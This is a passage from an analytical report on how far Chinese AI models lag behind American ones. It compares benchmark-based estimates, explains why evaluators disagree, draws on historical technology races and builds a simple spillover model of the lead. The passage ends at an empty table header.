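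In both cases the gap in points has more than doubled since July. To keep the gap at 5.2 points, a Chinese developer would have needed to reach about 169 by 9 November, a gain of 11.5 points in less than four months. Kimi K3 gained 6.3 points over Kimi K2.6 in three months. The lag in months is much less certain, since it could be anywhere from its July value to almost twice that.

The nine-month figure also appears in a headline of 27 November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), which continues "by up to nine months versus competitors". The original source of the figure is unclear, and the wording describes the worst case in a possible future. The figure matches the upper limit calculated from Kimi K3, but that may be a coincidence, and it shouldn't count as a separate measurement.

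Tests by Artificial Analysis also point to a widening gap. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reported that on 8 December the best Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index, MiniMax-M4, had 47 points, 18 behind Fable 5.2. The gap had been 4 points in January.

Those two gaps are not comparable, because the firm overhauled its tests in October, between the two measurements. The new version gives more weight to unpublished questions and to complex tasks for agents, where Chinese models do worse. Huxiu also reports that, over a little more than a month, the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1, so the gap grew from 12 points to 18. Unlike the fall in the rankings, this is evidence that American models really did pull ahead during the autumn, although it covers only a few releases.

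Part of the Chinese models' price advantage that had impressed Axios in July had also disappeared. On the same tests, Zhipu's GLM-5.4 scored 42 points at $5.08 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at $1.01. The best American model is still expensive, at $26.54 per task according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*.

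The lead is longer when estimated by forecasting when Chinese models will catch up. If they advance from Kimi K3's score at 13.8 points a year, Moonshot's pace up to July, one of them will reach 174 around the end of September 2027. That would be almost eleven months after Fable 5.2, close to the bottom of Anthropic's range. A successor to Kimi K3 that scored well above the trend would bring the date forward.

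### Widening, narrowing or fluctuating?

The table lists the main estimates in date order. For ECI entries that name a Chinese model, the lag is as of that model's release date, measured from the neighboring record-setting American models.

| Date | Source | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI | ECI, average lag | 7 months |
| May or June 2024 | Epoch AI | ECI, longest lag | 14 months |
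| January 2025 | Epoch AI scores | ECI, DeepSeek R1 | 1.1 to 4.3 months |
| May 2025 | Recorded Future | Benchmarks, Elo scores and expert views | 3 to 6 months |
| July 2025 | Epoch AI scores | ECI, Qwen3 reasoning model | 3.3 to 3.8 months |
| November 2025 | Epoch AI scores | ECI, Kimi K2 Thinking | 6.7 to 7.2 months |
| Early 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | Performance gap | 15% |
| March 2026 | Stanford AI Index | Performance gap | 2.7% |
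| 31 March 2026 | Epoch AI scores | ECI, Qwen 3.6 Plus | 7.8 to 9.7 months |
| April 2026 | CAISI | Own capability scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months |
| May 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | Performance gap | about 9% |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI scores | ECI, Qwen3.7-Max | 5.2 to 6.0 months |
| July 2026 | Epoch AI scores | ECI, Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| September 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | Performance gap | about 3% |
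| 9 November 2026 | Epoch AI scores | ECI, Kimi K3's score against the American trend | at most about 9 months |
| 8 December 2026 | Huxiu | Artificial Analysis index | 18 points |

The lag in months has fluctuated without a clear trend. Twelve Chinese models set a new national record on the ECI between January 2025 and July 2026. A straight line fitted to their lags, using the midpoint of each range, rises by 1.4 months a year, with a standard error of 1.1. Without DeepSeek R1, the line is flat. The rise is therefore too weak to show that the lead is growing, and the data don't show that it is disappearing either.

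These lags are also low points, since each is measured on the day a Chinese model set a record. Just before GLM-5.1 came out in April 2026, the lag was between 8 and 10 months. A lag of nine months in November would therefore be at the top of the recent range. If no Chinese model has improved on Kimi K3, however, the gap of 16.7 points is the widest since September 2023.

A single release could change the lag again. If a Chinese model matched Fable 5's score of 162.5 by the end of December, the lag would be less than seven months. Even measured from the nearest stronger American model, the lag would reach twelve months if every Chinese model stayed below GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 158.6 until 5 March 2027. Kimi K3 scored only 1.2 points less than that in July, and one of the newer Chinese models may already have passed it.

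## Why do measurements of the same gap disagree?

Measurements of the American lead disagree mainly because evaluators use different tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about two months behind the American frontier on the tests DeepSeek chose and about eight months behind on CAISI's. The results also depend on how evaluators weight and run the tests, and on whether they date a model from its completion or its release.

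Published estimates for 2026 vary widely. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put China's lag at 3 to 12 months, according to Huxiu. A Mozilla report put it at four months for open-weight models, according to the Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months or eight?

In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI reported results on nine benchmarks in five domains. Two were held out, meaning that developers could not train their models on the questions. One was a non-public set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which test abstract reasoning. The other was PortBench, a benchmark built by CAISI in which a model must rewrite a program in a different programming language.

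| Test | Domain | Held out? | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | No | 71% | 32% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | No | 81% | 74% | 73% |
| PortBench | Software | Yes | 78% | 44% | 41% |
| FrontierScience | Science | No | 79% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | No | 96% | 90% | 87% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | Yes | 79% | 46% | – |
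| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | No | 100% | 97% | 90% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | No | 96% | 96% | 93% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | No | 99% | 96% | 92% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro was within seven percentage points of GPT-5.5 on six of the tests and more than 30 points behind on the other three.

CAISI's overall scores of 800 for the DeepSeek model and 1,260 for GPT-5.5 imply a 14-fold difference in the odds of success. The benchmark percentages look closer than that because each benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose the DeepSeek model solves 90% of the easy half of a test and 10% of the hard half, for an average of 50%. With 14 times the odds, GPT-5.5 would solve 99% of the easy half and 61% of the hard half, for an average of 80%. The results on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 roughly follow this pattern.

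In DeepSeek's own technical report, its model looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. Opus 4.6 scored 999 on CAISI's scale, with about three times DeepSeek's odds of solving a task.

Inflated scores probably don't explain the difference, since CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Developers in both countries do tend to report better scores than outsiders find. SPAR Research's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) compared 194 pairs of self-reported and independent scores and found that the self-reported ones were five percentage points higher on average, with no statistically significant difference in this inflation between American and Chinese developers. Equal inflation doesn't change the gap, but comparing one developer's own score with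 an independent score for its rival can hide a gap of five points.

### Choosing and weighting the tests

Evaluators can calculate very different gaps from the same nine results. The table shows GPT-5.5's average lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro in percentage points.

| Way of averaging | Lead |
|---|---|
| Each domain counts equally | 20 |
| Each test counts equally | 14 |
| Only the six tests with the smallest gaps | 4 |
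| Only the three tests with the largest gaps | 35 |

CAISI weights the five domains equally, so ARC-AGI-2, the only abstract reasoning test among the nine, can count for as much as the three mathematics tests together. Equal weighting is defensible because three similar mathematics tests add little information. Weighting skills by their economic value is also defensible and would give a different gap.

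SPAR Research found almost as much variation between methods in a much larger set of 447 models. As of 20 March 2026, its estimates of the gap between the best American and Chinese models ranged from 1.4% to 6.8%, almost a fivefold difference. Stanford's 2.7% figure from the same month is within that range, so it reflects one method among several.

A single prominent result can also move such a figure quickly. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of the gap fell from 9% in May to 6% in June. The article linked the fall to Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which had topped a worldwide ranking for agentic coding, where models write software with little supervision. Yet on PortBench, another software test, GLM-5.2 scored only 42%, according to CAISI, slightly less than DeepSeek V4 Pro and far below GPT-5.5's 78%.

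Kimi K3 had equally mixed results. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, combined four benchmarks of the kinds of work that people now give to AI agents. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5, which would mean there was no lag. But the staff of their research firm, SemiAnalysis, still preferred Fable for everyday work. They attributed this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model and partly to benchmarks being an imperfect guide to real work.

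The newsletter Interconnects describes the same unevenness in open-weight models generally. They are very far behind on a few unusual tests, such as ARC-AGI-2 and WeirdML, but unexpectedly strong on many others. An evaluator could therefore make the gap look large or small by choosing tests from one group or the other. Statistical scales such as the ECI reduce this problem, but someone still has to choose which tests to include.

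### Saturated and contaminated tests

A benchmark is saturated when most strong models score close to the maximum, so their scores no longer show which is better. In December 2025, CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking found a much smaller gap between Chinese models and GPT-5 on a saturated benchmark than on an unsaturated one. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, GPT-5 scored 89.8%, Kimi 89.3%, and DeepSeek R1, from January 2025, 87.5%. Judging by MMLU-Pro alone, China had almost caught up with GPT-5 seven months before OpenAI released it. On Cybench, a cybersecurity test, GPT-5 scored 73.5%, Kimi 40.0% and DeepSeek R1 16.7%.

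Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which researchers design a benchmark to separate current models, developers improve their scores until it saturates, and a new benchmark replaces it. A gap hidden by saturated tests can therefore reappear when an index replaces those tests, as happened at Artificial Analysis in October 2026.

Contamination occurs when a benchmark's questions or answers end up in a model's training data, so the model can recall an answer instead of working it out. Developers can also raise their scores without using the actual questions, by training on many tasks that closely resemble them. Cloutier and colleagues consider this easy for public benchmarks. Held-out tests prevent memorization and make training on similar tasks harder, because developers know less about what the test contains.

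DeepSeek's model scored 74% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test, and 44% on PortBench. OpenAI's small model, GPT-5.4 mini, scored almost the same, with 73% and 41%. Either both companies over-trained on public software tests, or PortBench is better at separating the strongest models from the rest. CAISI's results can't show which explanation is right. To measure contamination directly, an evaluator would need to test the models on new questions of the same type and difficulty as the public ones and check whether scores fell.

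Uncertainty about the cause matters less for measuring the lead, because either way the public test misses a difference in ability that appears on unfamiliar work.

### Different lags for different skills

CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, found different lags for the same model. Overall, it was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which was six months older, but in cybersecurity it was similar to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

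Despite the shorter lag, GLM-5.2 was well behind the best American models in cybersecurity. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, a collection of security puzzles, it scored 39% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%. American models had improved so fast that this large gap in ability took only a few months to open. Opus 4.6 had scored 46% in February, and GPT-5.5 was out by the end of April.

A joint evaluation of Kimi K3 in July by UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, also found a large gap in cybersecurity. It used ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks involving real software vulnerabilities. Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe outcome, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take control of the target. The most capable models achieved it in 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

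The gap is smaller if partial progress counts. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on that measure, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, and suggests distillation as a possible explanation. The same runs can therefore be used to claim either that China has none of the most dangerous ability or that its score is somewhat less than half the American one.

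In another test, the evaluators had the models attack a simulated company network, a task of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the entire attack in one of its ten attempts, whereas two of the most capable models had completed it in six and seven. Measuring only whether a Chinese model can complete the attack at all would suggest that China has caught up, while measuring how reliably it can do so would still show a gap.

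### Prompts, budgets and safeguards

Two evaluators can give the same model the same questions and get different scores because they word their prompts differently. *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* (2025) found that small changes to prompts bias measured performance, even for strong models such as GPT-4.1. CAISI's mathematics tests used a prompt from Zhipu that specified the answer format, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. GLM-5.2 was within about 1.5 percentage points of GPT-5.5 on all three tests, so the prompt affected scores more than the choice between these two models did.

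Evaluators also limit how many tokens, or short pieces of text, a model may read and write. CAISI allowed up to a million on PortBench, counting input tokens less heavily than output tokens, and up to 500,000 on SWE-Bench Verified. It says its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in token limits, instructions and the software that lets the model use tools.

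The same token limit affects some models more than others. scaling01 notes that Kimi K3 generally needs more reasoning than American models to reach the same result, so a tight limit would hurt it more. An evaluator could instead give each model the same amount of money, which would help cheap models. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven tests where it compared them. Both rules are valid, but the first tests what a model can do with a given number of tokens, and the second tests what it can do for a given price.

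The treatment of safeguards is less even. American companies often put filters around their models to block dangerous requests. CAISI ran its capability tests on Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with these filters off. The Chinese models were open-weight and ran on CAISI's own servers without such filters. All the models kept the safeguards their developers had trained into them.

This arrangement makes sense for finding out which country has the more capable model, because a filter doesn't reflect the ability of the model behind it. But it overstates the advantage of an ordinary American customer, who gets the filtered version, especially in cybersecurity. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks on which CAISI checked its safeguards. The gap in what the two countries' models will do for the public can therefore be smaller than the gap in their capabilities.

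### Finished models and released models

Most estimates date a model from its release, although the developer has it earlier. Anthropic made an early version of Claude Mythos Preview available for internal use on 24 February 2026. It announced the model's release to selected partners on 7 April, six weeks later. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* points to evidence that some partners had access well before the announcement. Mythos Preview thus has at least three plausible starting dates (internal use, first partner access and the announcement), none of which is a general release.

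The public got a model of similar ability on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, three and a half months after internal use of Mythos Preview began. Cloutier and colleagues put the delay at 114 days, assuming that Mythos finished training in mid-February. This figure measures how long the public waited for comparable ability, not the release delay of one model, because Anthropic (2026) describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of a new model.

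To find the lag between finished models, an evaluator has to correct for the delays on both sides:

lag between finished models = lag between releases + American delay − Chinese delay

Suppose a Chinese model comes out five months after an equally capable American one. If the American company held its finished model for two months before release and the Chinese company held its own for half a month, the lag between the finished models is 6.5 months. If both companies had waited equally long, the lag would be five months. An estimate that adds the American delay but ignores the Chinese one overstates the lag.

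Scaling01 estimates the difference between the two delays, suggesting that American safety testing might add a month to the lead. Cloutier and colleagues reply that long delays are not new, since GPT-4 finished training 218 days, or about seven months, before its release. Measured from completion, the 14-month lag behind GPT-4 would be as much as 21 months. By these figures, the American delay was longer in 2023 than in 2026, so slower American releases can't easily explain why Chinese models now catch up faster.

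Unreleased models have a different effect. A secret American model far above anything in China leaves the backward-looking lag unchanged, but it widens the capability gap and probably lengthens the forward-looking lag. A secret Chinese model better than China's best public model would reduce all three. CAISI included Mythos Preview in its July results even though the public couldn't use it, while an index of public models has to leave it out. If evaluators include restricted models from only one country, the comparison is uneven.

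### The evaluators' interests

CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, whose leaders want American AI to succeed. When CAISI published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek's models, NIST, its parent agency, quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". Lutnick also said that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

Critics have questioned CAISI's eight-month estimate. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". It contrasts CAISI's chart, which appears to show a widening gap, with the Artificial Analysis index, where the gap had stayed about the same. In a Hacker News discussion, *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, one commenter said the charitable reading was that DeepSeek had tuned its model for public tests, and the less charitable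 one was that American models did best on "benchmarks that only the US government can run".

CAISI responds that it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance and did not select them by their results. This rules out one kind of manipulation, but an evaluator could still commit in advance to tests on which it expects American models to do well. The set can also change. By July, CAISI had dropped ARC-AGI-2 from its reported results and added ExploitBench.

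Only one of the nine tests, CAISI's private PortBench, is open to the objection that nobody else can run it. The non-public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles come from the ARC Prize Foundation, which is not part of the government, and CTF-Archive-Diamond is public. Without PortBench, GPT-5.5's average lead falls from 20 points to 17 if each domain still counts equally, so most of the gap doesn't depend on that test.

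Epoch AI's scores are better evidence that CAISI's estimate is sound, because Epoch is a private group that selects its own benchmarks, and its scores place DeepSeek V4 Pro slightly further behind than CAISI did. The Decoder's criticism of the trend applies more to how the chart looks than to CAISI's written finding that the American frontier tends to lead by roughly eight months.

The secrecy that protects private tests from contamination also prevents outsiders from checking them. The Hacker News commenter would not have been surprised if a Chinese-led evaluation had reached the opposite conclusion. CAISI could answer much of this criticism by letting an evaluator outside the US government run PortBench on the same models. Its work with the British institute on Kimi K3 was a step in that direction, although Britain is an American ally and ExploitBench, the main test in that evaluation,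 was already public.

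## How long did earlier technological leads last?

Earlier technological leads lasted from a few weeks to more than a decade. The longest depended on equipment or know-how that rivals could not get quickly, while the shortest came in races where both sides were already close to the goal. In AI, the first Chinese model to outscore GPT-4 came 18 months after it. Chinese developers have since matched several American advances in about four to eight months, though they have not yet matched the latest ones.

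### Nuclear weapons and space

The United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop several technologies that both considered vital. The table shows how long the second country took to repeat the first one's success.

| Technology | First | Second | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb, first test | US, July 1945 | USSR, August 1949 | 49 |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb, first test | US, November 1952 | USSR, November 1955 | 37 |
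| Satellite in orbit | USSR, October 1957 | US, January 1958 | 4 |
| Intercontinental missile in service | US, September 1959 | USSR, January 1960 | 4 |
| Human in space | USSR, April 1961 | US, May 1961 | 1 |
| Missile with separately aimed warheads in service | US, 1970 | USSR, 1975 | about 60 |

None of the six leads falls within Anthropic's range of 12 to 24 months. Three lasted four months or less and three lasted three years or more, which puts the median at about 20 months. In the short races, both countries had been building rockets for years and the loser was nearly finished when the winner succeeded, so a lag of one month doesn't measure how fast a country can copy another's technology.

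Espionage shortened the American atomic monopoly. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American bomb project, gave the Soviets the method for detonating a plutonium bomb and a sketch with its dimensions. According to *Stalin & the Bomb* (Carnegie Quarterly, 1995), an article about a history by David Holloway of Stanford, Soviet scientists would probably have needed until 1951 or 1952 to build a bomb without this help. The monopoly would have lasted between five and a half and seven and a half years instead of four, so spying removed between a quarter and almost half of it. By Chhabra's figures, distillation has removed half of today's American lead in AI.

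Although the Soviets already had the bomb's design, they needed four years from the start of their full-scale program to build one, longer than the three and a half years the Americans had needed to invent it. The historian Michael Gordin explains in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that the main delays were industrial. The Soviet economy was in ruins, and the United States controlled 97% of the world's known uranium.

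American officials expected these obstacles to delay the Soviets for much longer. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, told the Senate in November 1945 that a secret Soviet effort would probably take 15 to 20 years. In September 1948, less than a year before the Soviet test, the CIA judged mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. Gordin found that people with more access to secret information tended to give longer estimates. Groves knew about the uranium, but he did not foresee how much of a shattered economy Stalin would devote to the project. This is only one case, but it is a reason for caution when the holder of a lead predicts how long it will last.

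The hydrogen bomb shows that a determined rival can also catch up without stealing the design. *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) concludes from declassified Soviet documents that spies contributed little. Fuchs last had contact with the American program in 1946, five years before the Americans found a workable design. The design he had described to the Soviets was a dead end, and they later found the two-stage principle themselves.

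The 37-month lead also depends on what counts as a hydrogen bomb. In August 1953, nine months after the first American test, the Soviets exploded a simpler bomb that drew about a fifth of its energy from fusion. It was far less powerful than the American device, which weighed about 80 tons, but it was light enough for an aircraft to carry, so the Soviets were arguably ahead in deliverable hydrogen bombs.

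The leads in other rows depend just as much on which milestone is used. The first American in space did not go into orbit, and the first American to orbit did so ten months after the first Soviet. For long-range missiles, the Soviets were 15 months ahead in test flights but four months behind in deployment. Being first is also a poor guide to how many missiles a country has. By 1961, many American experts believed the Soviets had a large lead in missiles, but an intelligence estimate that year put the count at four Soviet missiles and about forty American ones, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022).

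These races are a fair guide to what a large state can do when it decides it must catch up. They are a weaker guide to typical lags, because the list includes only technologies that the second country eventually mastered. It excludes crewed Moon landings, for example, which the Soviet Union never achieved. Most of the races were also for single feats, so a country caught up for good once it repeated the feat, whereas an AI developer that matches last year's best model still has to match this year's.

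### How fast companies imitate each other

Commercial products provide a larger sample, and the rivals have more ordinary motives. *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, by the economist Edwin Mansfield, summarizes a study he published in 1981 with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner. The study covered 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery companies in the northeastern United States. Competitors had already imitated 34 of the products, and the innovating companies estimated what imitating the other 14 would take.

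Legal imitation cost 65% as much as the original innovation on average and took 70% as long, counting from the start of applied research to launch. For about half of the products, though, imitation took either less than 40% as long as the original innovation or longer than it. Patents gave limited protection, since competitors imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years.

Using data from 100 American firms, Mansfield reported in 1985 that rivals generally learned within 12 to 18 months that a company had decided to develop a product, and that they knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year.

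Together, the two studies show that a lead's length depends on when the imitator starts. Suppose a product takes three years to develop, and a rival needs 70% of that time, or 25 months. If the rival hears of the project after 12 to 18 months and starts at once, it launches one to seven months after the innovator. If it waits until it sees the finished product, it launches 25 months after.

AI models take less time to develop, so news of a project may reach rivals too late to help them. If a model takes a year to develop and a rival starts on the day of its release, Mansfield's average ratio gives a lag of a little over eight months. That is close to several of the lags measured for Chinese models, but the match may be a coincidence, since the ratio comes from ordinary products of half a century ago. At the same ratio, a lead of 12 to 24 months would require a development time of 17 to 34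 months.

*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* found that the most common delay before one company's work cited another's was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. These delays are much longer than Mansfield's because a company can understand a rival's work years before building on it. The shorter delay for science also suggests that published science spreads faster than technology that companies keep to themselves.

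The exceptions in Mansfield's sample matter most for long leads. For one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original innovation, often because the innovator had know-how from experience with related products that no patent disclosed. Scherer (2015) gives the example of new airliners, which may take an imitator as much money and time as they took the first company.

### Why some technologies resist copying

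Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that such exceptions have become the rule for advanced weapons because growing complexity made weapons harder to imitate, and this outweighed the effects of globalization and better communications. Their two main cases are a century apart.

In December 1906 Britain commissioned HMS Dreadnought, a battleship that made its predecessors obsolete. Germany had a comparable ship in service in October 1909, 34 months later. The American F-22 stealth fighter entered service in 2005, and China's J-20 followed in 2017. Even if the J-20 counts as a match, China took more than 11 years to catch up. *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (Gilli and Gilli, The Diplomat, 2019) described China as still behind in jet engines and aerospace software.

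They argue that this is because much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, meaning that people acquire it through practice and cannot fully write it down. War on the Rocks quotes former US defense secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors as writing that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." A spy can steal the drawings of a jet engine, for example, but the engineers who receive them still have to learn by trial and error how to make the parts reliable.

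Two cases cannot prove a general trend, and the Soviet atomic bomb shows that complexity delayed imitators in the 1940s too. But chipmaking equipment fits the Gillis' argument well. In 2013, the Dutch company ASML shipped its first production machines for extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on chips. For more than a decade afterward, no other company sold one, not even Nikon or Canon, which had long experience with earlier kinds of lithography. The machines depend on specialized suppliers whose work is also hard to copy, such as Zeiss, which makes the mirrors. ASML also kept improving its machines, so a rival that reproduced the 2013 model would still have been behind.

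### How long AI leads have lasted

The next table lists how long competitors took to match some well-known AI advances. Where the criterion is the ECI, a public model from another company must score higher to count as a match, which is stricter than Epoch AI's rule.

| Advance | Criterion for a match | First American rival | First Chinese rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Higher ECI score | almost 12 months (Claude 3 Opus) | 18 months (Qwen2.5-72B) |
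| o1-preview, September 2024 | Public model that reasons at length | 3.2 months (Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking) | 2.3 months (DeepSeek R1-Lite-Preview) |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | Higher ECI score | – | 4.3 months (DeepSeek R1) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Higher ECI score | 3.4 months (Gemini 3 Pro) | 8.0 months (GLM-5.1) |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | Higher ECI score | at most 4.1 months (Claude Fable 5) | 5.3 months (Kimi K3) |
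| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Higher rank in front-end coding | – | 1.2 months (Kimi K3) |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | Roughly equal ECI score | less than a month (GPT-6.2 Astra) | no known match |

GPT-4 is the only advance in the table that took Chinese developers more than a year to match. Other American companies, which could buy any chip they wanted, also needed almost a year, so a shortage of chips cannot explain most of that lead. A more likely reason is that few companies anywhere had trained a model on that scale, and the rest had to build the teams and computing clusters first. By 2025 several companies in both countries had built them.

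The first reasoning models spread much faster. OpenAI hid most of o1-preview's reasoning from users, but competitors learned from its release that the approach worked. DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model within ten weeks, sooner than Google. The preview was the same kind of model as o1-preview but not necessarily as capable overall. DeepSeek's R1, which did outscore o1-preview on the ECI, took almost twice as long.

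The American column is a rough guide to how long a lead lasts against a rival with plenty of chips. Since 2024, such leads have lasted about four months or less. Chinese developers took almost five months longer than the first American rival to pass GPT-5, and at least one month longer to pass GPT-5.3 Codex. If American rivals still need about four months, a twelve-month national lead would require Chinese developers to take about eight months longer than those rivals. The comparison is imperfect because American companies also learn from each other through shared customers and employees who change jobs.

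No Chinese model has yet matched Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Mythos Preview, so the lags for models that have been matched understate the typical lag. On Epoch's published scores, no Chinese model has reached Fable 5's overall level either, although Kimi K3 beat it in front-end coding after only 37 days.

### Which sources of a long lead does AI have?

Secrecy can preserve a lead when rivals do not know there is anything to find. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, invented a method of encryption in 1973 that American academics discovered independently in 1977. GCHQ's lead required no special equipment and lasted about four years. AI companies can keep their training methods secret, but they sell access to the models those methods produce. Competitors learn what is possible on the day of release and can test the model themselves. A company could hide more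 by keeping its best model internal, but it would give up the revenue from selling it.

Tacit knowledge gives frontier AI developers some protection. Training a very large model involves many practical decisions that no paper fully describes, so a team that has done it before has an advantage. But this knowledge spreads when employees change jobs, and developers write part of it down when they publish their methods.

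AI also differs from jet engines because a thief can steal the finished product. Someone with stolen engine drawings still has to build the engine, while a copy of a model's weights works as well as the original on suitable hardware. The thief would catch up with the current model without learning any of the tacit knowledge behind it, but would not know how to train the next one. The Gillis' argument therefore applies much more to the ability to keep making better models than to any existing model.

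The need for special equipment and materials is the strongest parallel between AI and the long leads of the past. The need for uranium delayed the Soviets even after they had the bomb's design, and frontier AI needs chips whose production depends on ASML's machines. The parallel is weaker because AI developers don't have to make their own chips. They can buy them, smuggle them or rent them abroad, while the Soviets had to find and process uranium on a large scale. Chipmakers and their suppliers have already held their lead for years, but it protects AI developers only as far as governments can control who uses the chips.

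## What would have to change for the lead to grow to 12 or 24 months?

The American lead would grow if Chinese developers learned less from American ones, if their own progress slowed, or if American progress sped up. In a simple model from growth economics, the rate at which China learns from the United States would have to fall by about 40% to lengthen a steady seven-month lag to 12 months. A 24-month lag would require a fall of about 70% and would still take years to develop.

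### A follower that learns from the leader

In 1966 the economists Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps described a country that adopts technology from the world's best practice. The further behind it is, the more it has left to adopt and the faster it improves. In the long run, it improves as fast as the best practice but stays a fixed distance behind. Robert Barro and Xavier Sala-i-Martin reached a similar result in 1997 with a different model, in which copying is cheaper than inventing but gets more expensive as the follower runs out of ideas to copy.

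A version for AI models needs three numbers:

- *r* is the leader's pace, in ECI points a year.
- *u* is the follower's unaided pace, meaning how fast it would improve if it learned nothing from the leader.
- *s* is the spillover rate, the share of the capability gap that the follower closes each year by learning from the leader through any channel.

If the gap is *G* points, the follower improves by *u* + *sG* points a year, so the gap changes each year by

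*r* − *u* − *sG*

When the gap is small, the follower has little to learn and falls further behind. When the gap is large, the follower learns a lot and catches up somewhat. The two effects balance at

steady gap = (*r* − *u*)/*s*

Dividing by *r* turns the gap into time, so the steady lag in years is (1 − *u*/*r*)/*s*. If the gap starts at some other value, it moves toward the steady one along an exponential curve:

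*G*(*t*) = steady gap + (starting gap − steady gap) × e^(−*st*)

Epoch AI's trend line gives *r* = 14. At that pace, China's average lag of seven months since 2023 equals 8.2 points. That is close to the 8-point average gap Epoch AI found between the best open-weight and closed models since January 2026. If China's unaided pace is half the American one (*u* = 7), spillover must supply the other 7 points a year, so *s* = 7/8.2, or about 0.86.

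Nobody has measured *u* or *s*. Test scores show only the follower's total pace, *u* + *sG*, and many pairs of values give the same total. A follower with *u* = 3.5 and *s* = 1.29 would also trail by seven months. The model therefore illustrates how a lead behaves but doesn't estimate how much China depends on American technology.

There are hints about both numbers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, which is a reason to expect a low *u*. Spillover may explain why, after GPT-4, the best Chinese score rose at a rate of 14 points a year between November 2023 and June 2024, while the American frontier rose at about 6. But several Chinese companies were building their first large models in those months, so they might have improved quickly without learning much from the Americans.

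### How far learning would have to fall

The table shows what a longer lead would require under each assumption about *u*, starting from a steady lag of seven months.

| | *u* = 7 | *u* = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of China's progress that comes from spillover | 50% | 75% |
| *s* for a steady lag of 7 months | 0.86 | 1.29 |
| *s* for a steady lag of 12 months | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| *s* for a steady lag of 24 months | 0.25 | 0.38 |
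| Time to a 12-month lag if all spillover stops | 10 months | 7 months |
| Time to a 24-month lag if all spillover stops | 34 months | 23 months |

The steady lag is inversely proportional to *s*, so going from seven months to 12 requires cutting *s* by 42%, and going to 24 requires cutting it by 71%, whatever the value of *u*. *u* determines how quickly the lead grows after the cut.

Slowing China's own progress has less effect. With *s* at 0.86, a follower that made no progress of its own would still be only 14 months behind, because it would keep copying. With *s* at 1.29, it would be nine months behind. Chip controls could not produce a 24-month lead in either case just by reducing *u*. They would also have to make it harder to learn from American models, as McGuire expects them to.

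The same ceiling applies if the leader speeds up. If the American pace doubled to 28 points a year while *u* stayed at 7 and *s* at 0.86, the steady gap would triple to 24.5 points. The steady lag would rise only from seven months to ten and a half, because the follower would learn faster when it had more to learn.

Time is the other obstacle. The next table shows the lag after a sudden cut in spillover, with *u* = 7.

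| Spillover rate after the cut | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
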